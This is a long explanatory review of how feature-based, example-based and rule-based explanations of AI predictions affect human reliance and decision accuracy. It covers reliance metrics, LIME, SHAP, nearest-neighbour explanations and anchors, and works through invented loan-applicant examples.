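# Feature-based, example-based and rule-based explanations of AI predictions: which helps people decide better?

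## AI-assisted decisions and how their quality is measured

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing an AI system's prediction for the case. People make such decisions in lending, medicine, hiring and criminal justice. For example, a loan officer sees an applicant's income, savings, time in their present job and the sum requested, along with a prediction that the applicant will default, made by a model trained on the bank's past loans. The officer can accept or overrule the prediction, and remains responsible for the decision either way.

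The bank can add an explanation of the prediction. A feature-based explanation scores how far each item in the application pushed the prediction towards default or repayment. Ten months in the job might count heavily towards default, and the savings a little towards repayment. An example-based explanation shows one or more past applicants who resemble this one. It may also show the model's predictions for them and whether they repaid. A rule-based explanation is an if-then statement, such as "if the applicant has held the job for under a year and wants to borrow more than half a year's income, the model predicts default."

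*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes the hope that explanations will help people work out when to rely on the AI and when not to. Experiments have given mixed results, partly because the same result can look like a success on one measure and be a failure on another.

### Two workflows

In the concurrent workflow, which some researchers call AI-first, the participant sees the case and the prediction together and decides once. In the sequential workflow, also called human-first, the participant decides alone, then sees the prediction and may revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which 20 used the sequential workflow and 4 the concurrent one; some used both.

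The sequential workflow is popular because it records what the person would have done without help, but it also changes what the person does. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output from the start, others only after entering a provisional diagnosis. Those who entered a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis when the AI disagreed. A low rate of switching in a sequential experiment may therefore be partly due to the procedure. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) suspect this of their own results in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, although their measures require a first decision. The sequential workflow also differs from practice in many workplaces, where nobody makes a separate first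 decision, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. The prediction is already there when the officer opens the file.

As a compromise, Chen and colleagues had participants go through 16 cases alone and then the same 16 in a new order with the AI's help. The participants often did not notice the repetition.

That experiment also shows why a model's test accuracy can mislead. The two models were right on 80.8% and 75.4% of their test data, but the researchers picked 10 cases that the model got right and 6 that it got wrong, because they wanted enough errors to see how people handled them. The experienced accuracy, meaning how often the AI was right on the cases a participant saw, was therefore 62.5%. The gap was larger in a study by Schemmer and colleagues, where a model with 86% accuracy was right on half of the cases shown to participants. Anyone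 asking whether people did better than the AI has to compare the two on the cases participants saw.

### Accuracy, agreement and reliance

Decision accuracy is the share of a person's final decisions that match the correct answer. It is the most common measure, and 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review report it. Decision accuracy does not show how the person reached those decisions.

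Agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's prediction, is a flawed measure of reliance, partly because it doesn't depend on whether the AI was right. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person who follows 7 of its 10 predictions. If the person follows the 7 correct predictions and overrules the 3 wrong ones, every final decision is correct. If the person instead overrules 3 correct predictions and follows all the wrong ones, accuracy falls to 40%, although agreement is still 70%.

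The second defect is that people often agree with an AI because they had already reached the same answer. An officer who would have refused the applicant anyway has not relied on the prediction. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out that researchers can't distinguish reliance from this kind of agreement unless they record each person's decision before showing the advice.

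The usual definitions of error inherit part of this problem. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. On a simple count, a person who was wrong from the start, and whom a wrong AI then confirmed, has over-relied. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out. They look only at cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is correct, which gives two rates:

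Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. A person who always accepts the AI's advice scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a person who never changes their answer scores the reverse, so neither rate means much without the other. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), one of several later studies to use these rates, reports them alongside the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

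The most demanding standard is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues applied this standard to explanations, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. They had noticed that earlier experiments found gains from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team. In that situation, people can improve simply by deferring to the AI more often.

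### An example with 20 cases

In an invented example, two loan officers, Ana and Ben, judge the same 20 applications, choosing between two possible answers for each. Before seeing the AI's advice, both give the same answers and are right in 12 cases (60%). The AI is right in 14 (70%). Neither officer changes an answer that matches the AI's.

| Before the advice | Cases | Ana ends right | Ben ends right |
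|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and AI both right | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Officer wrong, AI right | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Officer right, AI wrong | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Officer and AI both wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 14 (70%) | 15 (75%) |

Ana switches to the AI's answer in 4 of the 5 cases where she should (RAIR 0.80), but keeps her own answer in only 1 of the 3 where the AI is wrong (RSR 0.33). Her final accuracy is 70%, which is ten points better than she would have done alone but no better than the AI alone. Ben switches in only 3 of the 5 cases (RAIR 0.60) but keeps his own answer in all 3 where the AI is wrong (RSR 1.00). He reaches 75% and so achieves complementary performance. Ana still scores higher than Ben on agreement with the AI, because her final answer matches the AI's in 18 cases and his matches in 15.

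An officer who always chose correctly between their own initial answer and the AI's would get 17 of the 20 cases right, or 85%. In the last three cases, both answers are wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues give the general condition for beating the AI. The number of wrong predictions that the person resists must exceed the number of right predictions that the person refuses:

RSR × (cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right)

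This is 3 against 2 for Ben and 1 against 1 for Ana, so she only matches the AI. The condition assumes that decisions don't change when the person and the AI agree from the start. Complementary performance also requires the person to do better with the AI than alone, which both officers do.

Ana and Ben both fall short of 85%, but for different reasons. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these reasons by comparing each user with an ideal user who follows the AI equally often but chooses the best cases in which to do so. Ana sides with the AI in 6 of the 8 disagreements. An ideal user with 6 switches would accept all 5 correct predictions and one wrong one, and score 80%. So Ana loses 5 points by following the AI too often, which the paper calls reliance loss, and another 10 by following it in the wrong cases, which it calls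 discrimination loss. Ben sides with the AI only 3 times, each time correctly, so his 10-point loss is all reliance loss, from following the AI too seldom. The paper's benchmark is the score a perfectly rational user could expect with the information available. In real lending this would be below 85%, because nobody can tell for certain from an application who will repay.

### Telling right advice from wrong

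A person who cannot tell good predictions from bad ones accepts both at the same rate. Schoeffer and colleagues work out what follows for two-option decisions. If the AI is right with probability p and the person follows it with probability A, the expected accuracy is

A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

With p and A both at 70%, this comes to 58%. Accuracy rises with A, reaching a maximum equal to the AI's own accuracy when the person follows every prediction. An explanation that only makes people more willing to agree can therefore bring a sceptical officer up to the level of the model. That may be worth having, but the bank would do as well using the model alone. For the officer to be more accurate than the model, the explanation has to raise acceptance of right predictions more than acceptance of wrong ones.

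Accuracy alone may not show which of these has happened. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example in which an AI is right 70% of the time and two explanations each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one explanation, people follow the AI in 30% of cases, and it is right in all of them. With the other, they follow it in 90% of cases and are wrong every time they overrule it.

Real data show the same ambiguity. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate-reliance scores by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet the explanations' effect on people's willingness to follow the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Guo and colleagues found a related pattern when they re-analysed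 the law-school admission questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. People followed the AI somewhat more than was optimal, but this caused little loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

Greater trust in an AI doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does, and the two are only loosely connected. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendation. Among the 199 people whom Schemmer and colleagues asked to spot fake hotel reviews, those who trusted the AI more had a slightly higher RAIR and a slightly lower RSR. Whether more trust improves decisions therefore depends on how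 often the AI is right when the person is wrong, and how often the reverse is true. If greater trust led Ben to behave like Ana, he would gain one correct decision and lose two.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises a deeper objection to judging reliance by outcomes at all. In its example, two identical loan applications receive the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told them apart. The paper proposes calling reliance appropriate when the person follows the AI wherever it can be expected to do better than the person. This is fairer to the loan officer but harder to measure, because it requires estimating how likely the person and the AI each are to be right on each case. Most experiments still judge reliance by outcome,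 and with a few dozen decisions per person, some of what they record is luck.

Fok and Weld also show that good reliance does not guarantee good decisions. They imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right, but one is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%. With the AI they reach 82% and 55%, so the second person still gets nearly half the images wrong despite relying on the AI as well as the first.

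### Prediction, confidence and explanation

A screen can show a prediction, a stated confidence and an explanation, which are easy to confuse in reports of experiments. The prediction is the model's answer, such as "default". The stated confidence is a number attached to that answer, such as 62%. The explanation is the set of feature scores, the past cases or the rule. Each can appear without the others. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists saw a prediction and a confidence score for every finding, but no explanation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes showing an explanation without a recommendation, which might lead people to read the explanation more carefully.

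In an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on fake hotel reviews, some participants saw the model's prediction with a heatmap of influential words, and others saw it with a statement of the model's overall accuracy. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the experiment and found that reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but that the group shown the accuracy figure had less discrimination loss, meaning they were better at choosing when to follow the AI.

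A fair test of an explanation therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same predictions and confidence scores but no explanation. Fok and Weld's survey of past experiments lists eight results in which people with explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone. In three of them, people who saw only the predictions and confidence scores also outperformed both, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped. Fok and Weld credit the explanations in the other five, where people could use them to check the AI's answer, for instance by following a highlighted path through a maze.

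## How the three kinds of explanation are produced and what each one says

### An invented applicant

Carla earns £30,000 a year, has been in her present job for ten months and has savings of £4,000. She wants to borrow £18,000, which is 60% of a year's income. The bank's model puts her probability of default at 62%, and it predicts "default" for anyone at 50% or above. Carla, the bank and all the numbers about them in this section are invented. The model is far simpler than a real one, so that a reader can check the arithmetic. It uses only three facts about each applicant:

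| Predicted probability of default (invented) | Savings under £3,000 | Savings £3,000 to £20,000 | Savings over £20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year or more in the job, loan up to half a year's income | 30% | 22% | 2% |
| Under a year in the job, loan up to half a year's income | 40% | 32% | 12% |
| A year or more in the job, loan over half a year's income | 35% | 27% | 7% |
| Under a year in the job, loan over half a year's income | 70% | 62% | 42% |

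One applicant in five has been in their job for less than a year, and one in five asks for more than half a year's income. Savings are under £3,000 for 60% of applicants, between £3,000 and £20,000 for 36%, and over £20,000 for 4%. These three facts are independent of one another, and the average prediction over all applicants is 30%.

A short time in the job matters much more when the loan is large. For someone with Carla's savings, it raises the probability from 22% to 32% if the loan is small, and from 27% to 62% if the loan is large. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the methods below differ in how much of it they show.

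### LIME

Most feature-based explanations in the experiments come from LIME or SHAP. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to run the model, whatever is inside it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case x as the simple model g that minimises

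L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model to be explained, z is an altered copy of the case, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which features of the original the copy still has. L is a sum of squared errors weighted by πₓ(z), which is larger for copies closer to the original. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits how many features the explanation contains.

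For text, the features are words, and LIME removes some of them at random. For images they are patches, which it greys out. The standard software treats tables of numbers, such as loan records, differently. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out its steps:

1. Split the range of each feature into bins, by default four, with equal numbers of training cases in each.
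2. Make a copy by picking a bin at random for every feature and drawing a value from within that bin.
3. Run the model on the copy.
4. Mark each feature 1 if the copy is in the same bin as the original and 0 if it is not. Give the copy the weight exp(−c ÷ 2ν²), where c is the number of zeros and ν, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls.
5. After many copies, fit a linear model to the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the feature scores.

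A real run needs thousands of copies. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Eight are enough for Carla, one for each combination of keeping or changing her three facts. The changed values are a year or more in the job, a loan of up to half a year's income, and savings under £3,000. With ν at about 0.6, each changed fact divides a copy's weight by four.

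| What differs from Carla (invented) | Weight | Model's probability | LIME's linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 62% | 61% |
| Savings | 1/4 | 70% | 69% |
| Loan | 1/4 | 32% | 36% |
| Job | 1/4 | 27% | 31% |
| Loan and savings | 1/16 | 40% | 44% |
| Job and savings | 1/16 | 35% | 39% |
| Job and loan | 1/16 | 22% | 6% |
| All three | 1/64 | 30% | 14% |

The best fit starts at 14 points, adds 30 for the short time in the job and 25 for the large loan, and subtracts 8 for the savings. The loan officer would see these three adjustments as bars. The fit is close for copies that resemble Carla and poor for those that don't, because similar copies get more weight. It is off by 16 points when both the job and the loan differ from hers, because a sum of separate scores cannot represent an interaction. The bars would not show the officer that the job matters so much only because the loan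 is large.

The scores also depend on the bandwidth. If all eight copies had equal weight, the job would score 22.5 instead of 30 and the loan 17.5 instead of 25, although neither Carla nor the model has changed. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that with some bandwidths a feature's score can fall to zero. They also prove that when the model is linear, LIME's scores are proportional to the model's coefficients, and features that the model ignores score zero, apart from sampling noise. For models built from decision trees, however, they found artefacts that could mislead a reader. Because of the bins, Carla would get the same explanation at nine months in the job as at ten, but could get an entirely different one at twelve.

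It is also debatable how local the method is. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that LIME draws its copies from every bin, so they resemble the whole population more than people similar to Carla, and only the weights make the fit favour copies close to her. The copies are also drawn at random. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise because of the weights, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. An officer who sees one set of bars cannot tell how much a second run would change them.

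### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the average prediction and divides the difference between that and the prediction for the case among the features. For Carla, the difference is 62 − 30 = 32 points. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value shares out a joint gain among the players who produced it. The score of feature i is

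φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. A feature's score is therefore the average change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known.

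Before anyone knows anything about Carla, the prediction is the average of 30%. Learning first that she has been in her job for under a year raises it to 42%, the size of the loan then raises it to 66%, and her savings bring it down to 62%. In this order the job adds 12 points and the loan 24. If the loan comes first, it raises the prediction only to 38%, and the job then adds 28. The job comes before the loan in half of the six possible orders, so it scores (12 + 28) ÷ 2 = 20 and the loan scores (24 + 8) ÷ 2 = 16. The savings subtract 4 in every order. The scores and the starting average add up exactly to the prediction:

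30 + 20 + 16 − 4 = 62

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have it along with two other properties: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more (consistency). LIME's usual weights do not guarantee local accuracy, and in Carla's case its scores add up to 61 instead of 62.

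LIME and SHAP also make different comparisons. LIME gave Carla's savings −8, the difference between her savings band and the band below it, which all the altered copies used. SHAP gave them −4, the difference between her band and the average applicant. Both numbers describe the model correctly, but an officer who sees only one has to know which comparison it is based on.

Exact Shapley values soon become slow to compute, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Carla's three features give 8 sets, while the eleven features in a loan experiment by Cau and Spano (2025), *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, give 2,048. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. Software therefore approximates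 the values. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, fits a linear model to altered copies much as LIME does, but chooses weights that make the result approach the Shapley values.

Many of these approximations assume that the features are independent. They are independent in the Carla's bank example by design, but real applicants with high incomes tend to have larger savings and ask for larger loans. When the software combines one person's income with another's savings, it may run the model on applicants who would rarely exist and use those predictions to calculate the scores.

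Like LIME, SHAP hides the interaction. The officer sees only the 20 points for Carla's job, which are the average of 12 and 28. Feature scores also don't show which other cases they apply to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. In a review that calls a film "not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive score. A reader who assumed that "not" also counts as positive in "not good" would be wrong about the model.

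Feature scores usually appear on screen as bars or coloured words. Cau and Spano drew one bar per loan attribute, green for acceptance and purple for rejection. Chen and colleagues used bars for income predictions and coloured the words in biographies, giving the strongest shades to the words with the largest LIME scores.

### Similar cases and prototypes

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the past cases that are closest to the present one. Closeness needs a definition, and for tables a common choice is the standardised Euclidean distance:

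d(x, z) = √ Σ ((xⱼ − zⱼ) ÷ sⱼ)²

Here xⱼ and zⱼ are the values of feature j in the two cases, and sⱼ is its standard deviation, the typical spread of its values. Without dividing by sⱼ, a difference of £500 in savings would outweigh a difference of 50 months in the job just because 500 is the larger number. Features such as occupation have no natural scale, so Chen and colleagues turned each category into its own column of ones and zeros before calculating distances.

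Suppose that the standard deviations at Carla's bank are 40 months for time in the job, 20 percentage points for the loan as a share of annual income, and £5,000 for savings. Her three nearest neighbours are these:

| Past applicant (invented) | Months in job | Loan as share of income | Savings | Distance from Carla | Model's prediction | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 9 | 58% | £4,500 | 0.14 | Default | Repaid |
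| Second | 14 | 56% | £3,500 | 0.24 | Repay | Repaid |
| Third | 6 | 70% | £2,000 | 0.65 | Default | Defaulted |

The second neighbour differs from Carla by only four months in the job and a little in loan size and savings, yet the model predicts repayment for that person. The formula measures how similar two applicants' features are, without considering where the model's prediction changes. An attentive officer might infer that Carla's prediction depends on a few months of employment, but would have to work that out alone, because the explanation does not show which features mattered. Once standardised, every feature also counts equally in the distance, including any that the model does not use.

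Showing more neighbours gives a fuller picture, but each extra one takes time to read and is less similar to the present case than the one before. Chen and colleagues showed two and Cau and Spano showed three, highlighting the values that differed from the present case to make reading easier. The number shown can also change the impression an explanation leaves. Carla's two nearest neighbours both repaid but the third defaulted, so adding the third case raises the default rate the officer sees from zero to one in three.

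Distances between raw inputs work badly for images, because two photographs of the same bird can differ in almost every pixel. Researchers therefore often compare what happens inside the model. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns it into a long list of numbers called activations. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, store these lists for all the training cases. When a new case arrives, they search every layer for the training cases whose activations are most like its own. They measure likeness by cosine similarity:

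similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

This measure equals 1 when two lists are proportional to each other and falls as their patterns diverge. Neighbours found this way are cases the network processed similarly, so they are more informative about the model than neighbours found from raw inputs. Casolin and colleagues used a simpler version in their bird-recognition study. They compared activations from only the last convolutional layer, one of the layers that detect visual patterns, and showed the two closest training images.

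Papernot and McDaniel also use the neighbours to judge the prediction. They take 75 neighbours per layer and count how many, across all layers, have a true label other than the predicted one. They then make the same count for held-out cases with known labels. If few of those cases have a count at least as high, the training data give the prediction little support. This measure of support was below 10% on distorted images and on images of kinds absent from the training data, while the network's own confidence was between 20% and 50%. The neighbours can therefore help identify cases unlike any in the training data.

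Some example-based explanations show prototypes, which are typical members of a class. A prototype of "default" at Carla's bank might be someone with three months in the job, a loan of 80% of a year's income and savings of £200. It shows the officer roughly what the model associates with default, but the officer could see the same prototype for every applicant with that prediction, whereas a nearest neighbour is chosen for its similarity to Carla. Chen and colleagues explain that prototypes help people see why the model puts a case in a class, while similar cases shown with their predictions and true outcomes can also show how the model might go wrong.

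### Anchors

The usual rule-based explanation is the anchor, an if-then rule that all but fixes the model's prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it two years after LIME, partly to deal with the problem of not knowing where a feature score applies. A rule A is an anchor for a case x if x satisfies it and if

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), for copies z that satisfy A) ≥ τ

The copies keep the features named in the rule and vary the rest. For tables, the method fills in the rest from real rows in a separate set of data. The threshold τ is usually 0.95. Where several rules qualify, the method prefers the one with the greatest coverage:

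coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A, for copies z of any kind)

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues describe an anchor more simply, as a rule under which changes to the other features do not affect the prediction. The formal definition is a little weaker, because it allows up to one exception in twenty when τ is 0.95.

For example, Ribeiro and colleagues found anchors for a model of real loans from the Lending Club website. One rule was that a FICO credit score of 649 or less leads to a prediction of "bad loan". Another rule needed two conditions, a score between 649 and 699 and a loan of between $5,400 and $10,000, to lead to a prediction of "good loan".

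The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For Carla, the possible rules are these:

| Rule (invented) | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 3.8% | 100% |
| Savings £3,000 to £20,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Under a year in the job | 19.2% | 20% |
| Loan over half a year's income | 19.2% | 20% |
| Under a year in the job, savings £3,000 to £20,000 | 20% | 7.2% |
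| Loan over half a year's income, savings £3,000 to £20,000 | 20% | 7.2% |
| Under a year in the job, loan over half a year's income | 96% | 4% |
| All three conditions | 100% | 1.4% |

No single condition comes near 95% precision. The job and loan conditions together reach 96%, and the exceptions are applicants with over £20,000 in savings. Adding the savings condition would raise precision to 100% but cut coverage by almost two thirds, so the search returns the two-condition rule. *MAnchors* (2025) describes how each added condition tends to raise precision and lower coverage, turning a general explanation into a specific one.

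A real model has far too many possible rules to list in a table, and the search can only estimate their precision by running the model on sampled copies. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines with as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull draws a copy that satisfies the rule and checks whether the model still gives the original prediction. A procedure called KL-LUCB keeps a range of plausible values for each rule's precision. At every step it samples from the rule with the best estimate so far and from the rival whose range reaches highest, and it stops when the rival can no longer be better by more than a small tolerance. It therefore draws few samples for rules that are clearly worse, such as the one based on Carla's savings. It needs more when the difference is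 small, and confirming with confidence that a precision of 96% exceeds 95% would take well over a thousand draws.

The full method uses a beam search, which carries forward the ten most precise candidates at each step, because keeping only the best one would make a poor early choice impossible to undo. The method also discards any candidate with lower coverage than the best anchor found so far, since adding conditions can only reduce coverage. The working software does not entirely match published descriptions. *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of anchors for text, reports that the default software looks for the shortest qualifying rule, because coverage takes a lot of computation to measure and short rules tend to cover more.

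Carla's rule shows the interaction that the feature scores hid, because it combines conditions on the job and the loan. But it does not show the officer how much each condition matters, whether Carla's savings count in her favour, or how close she is to the 50% line. It also does not cover applicants who fail one of its conditions, for whom the model might predict either outcome.

Anchors often cover few cases. Across three datasets and three types of model, Ribeiro and colleagues found that an anchor applied on average to between 1.1% and 28.6% of new cases. Precision on these cases averaged slightly under 95% for two of the nine models, because the guarantee holds only for the copies used in the search. Predictions near the model's dividing line tend to need the longest rules. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions,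 including his age band, race, occupation and country. A reader learns little from such a rule except that the model was close to predicting the opposite.

### Counterfactual explanations

Several of the experiments include a fourth kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which states what would have to be different for the model's prediction to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though presenting several different changes may be more useful than presenting only the smallest. Carla's predicted probability of default would be 27% if she had been in her job two months longer, or 32% if her loan were £15,000 instead of £18,000. Either change would turn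 the prediction to "repay".

### Fidelity to the model and correctness

An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model does, which is different from whether the model's prediction matches the true outcome. The two are easy to confuse, especially with anchors, where a reader could mistake a precision of 96% for a 96% chance that Carla will default.

The 96% precision of her rule means that the model predicts default for 96 of every 100 applicants who satisfy both conditions. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 64 of those 96 will default, so the prediction is right about two times in three. A worse model could have a rule with higher precision and coverage. For example, if a model predicted default for everybody, a rule with no conditions would have 100% precision and 100% coverage, however many applicants repaid. People could also misread these figures in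 practice. Cau and Spano showed participants in their rule group the rule's precision and coverage on the same screen as the model's confidence in the case and its 83% accuracy on test data.

Feature scores have the same limit. Garreau and von Luxburg recall a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, probably because asthmatic patients in the data had received the quickest treatment. A faithful explanation of this model would show asthma reducing the risk, which is dangerously wrong as medicine, and a doctor would notice the error only by already knowing that asthma is bad for people with pneumonia. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing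 to do with either topic. The model would probably have been less accurate on posts from elsewhere, and a reader had to know what the words meant to see why.

Showing neighbours with their true outcomes adds information from outside the model. Carla's nearest neighbour was almost identical to her and repaid, although the model would have predicted default. Feature scores and anchors could not show this, because neither calculation uses true outcomes. If every past loan had turned out the opposite way but the trained model stayed the same, only the last column of the neighbours table would change, while Carla's LIME scores, SHAP scores and anchor would stay the same.

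This evidence is often weak. If 62% is accurate for people like Carla, 38 in every 100 of them repay, so finding one among her neighbours is unsurprising. In the two tasks Chen and colleagues used, someone who copied the nearest neighbour's true outcome would have been right in 63% of cases in one task and 60% in the other. Participants therefore had to reason about the similarities and differences to gain much from the examples.

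Cau and Spano's study showed neighbours with the model's predictions but not their true outcomes. Casolin and colleagues left out both predictions and true outcomes, reasoning that labels could give people who saw examples information that feature-based explanations do not contain. When an experiment shows true outcomes with its examples, any advantage over feature scores may come from the outcomes rather than the examples.

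## Theories of why one kind should help more than another

Researchers have several accounts of how explanations help people decide, and these imply different answers about which kind should help most. None of them is a complete theory. The 2019 literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* found many hypotheses about explanation in psychology, a good number of them backed by experiments, but no comprehensive theory that makes strong predictions. Few of these accounts include a comparison of all three kinds of explanation, so some predictions must be inferred from their premises.

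### Knowledge of the task

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate three things a person might understand. The task decision boundary is the true relation between cases and outcomes, such as which applicants repay. The model decision boundary is the relation between cases and the model's predictions. Model error covers the cases where the two differ. An officer who sees the prediction "default" already knows which side of the model's boundary Carla is on. To improve on the model, the officer has to know something about the task or the model's errors.

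The argument's premises are that methods such as LIME, SHAP and anchors calculate an explanation from the model alone, and that the model already gives the best prediction it can, so it contains nothing further that would correct that prediction. Such an explanation therefore cannot tell a person more about the true outcome than the prediction does, unless the person adds some knowledge of the task. The paper's example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. Highlighting "basketball" shows the alien that the model links this string of characters to sport, but not whether that link is correct.

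An officer who knew nothing about lending would be in the same position as the alien. SHAP scores might show that Carla's 62% is not far above the 50% line, which makes the prediction less certain, but following it would still be the officer's best option.

People can judge an explanation using what they know about relevance (whether a feature should count at all) and mechanism (whether it should count in that direction), but this knowledge can be wrong. In one well-known set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" helps distinguish fake reviews from real ones, because the people paid to invent reviews of Chicago hotels rarely mentioned particular streets or neighbourhoods. Most people would say the word has no bearing on whether a review is fake, so an explanation that highlights it could teach them something new or lead them to reject a correct prediction.

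Feature scores show the relevance and direction of every feature, so an officer who knows lending can check them against that knowledge. A rule shows relevance and direction only for the features it names. Similar cases don't show either directly, but if they come with true outcomes, the first premise no longer holds, because the outcomes come from outside the model. Chen, Liao and colleagues argue that such examples can give people new ideas about which features matter and signal that a prediction is unreliable. Feature scores and rules should therefore help only people who already know the task, while examples with true outcomes could also help others. If an experimenter removes the outcomes, that advantage should disappear.

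Chen, Feng and colleagues tested part of this on 242 people, who judged from age and education whether someone earned over $50,000. Some participants saw the two features labelled "A" and "B", which gave them little basis for their own judgment. They agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, against 54.3% for those who saw the real names. This gap is unsurprising, since half of the AI's predictions contradicted what most people believe about education and income. A second comparison is more informative because it held the predictions constant. The 70 participants with the expected beliefs agreed with the AI 90.7% of the time when the explanation fitted those beliefs and 83.6% when it did not. The explanation therefore affected how willing people were to agree, but the experiment used an invented model and did not measure whether decisions improved.

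One weakness of this account is that "intuition" covers almost anything a person might know, so researchers can use it to explain any result unless they measure it beforehand, as this experiment did. The theorems also describe the most that a perfectly rational person could learn from an explanation. A tired officer might still take in more from one explanation than from another containing the same information.

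### Induction, abduction and deduction

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, start from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of inference. In this theory an inference links a cause, a rule and an effect, and a person who has two of them can work out the third. The kinds of explanation differ in which part they leave to the person:

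| Explanation | Style of reasoning | What the screen supplies | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | Induction | Cases and the model's answer | Find the general rule |
| Highlighted features | Abduction | The answer and a hint of how the model weighs features | Choose the likeliest cause |
| Rule | Deduction | The conditions, the rule and the answer | Decide whether to trust it |

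Each style can lead to its own errors. Induction can go wrong when the cases are few or unusual. An officer might conclude from Carla's two nearest neighbours, who both repaid, that applicants like her are safe. The officer might also pick the wrong common feature, such as savings under £5,000, which all three of her neighbours had.

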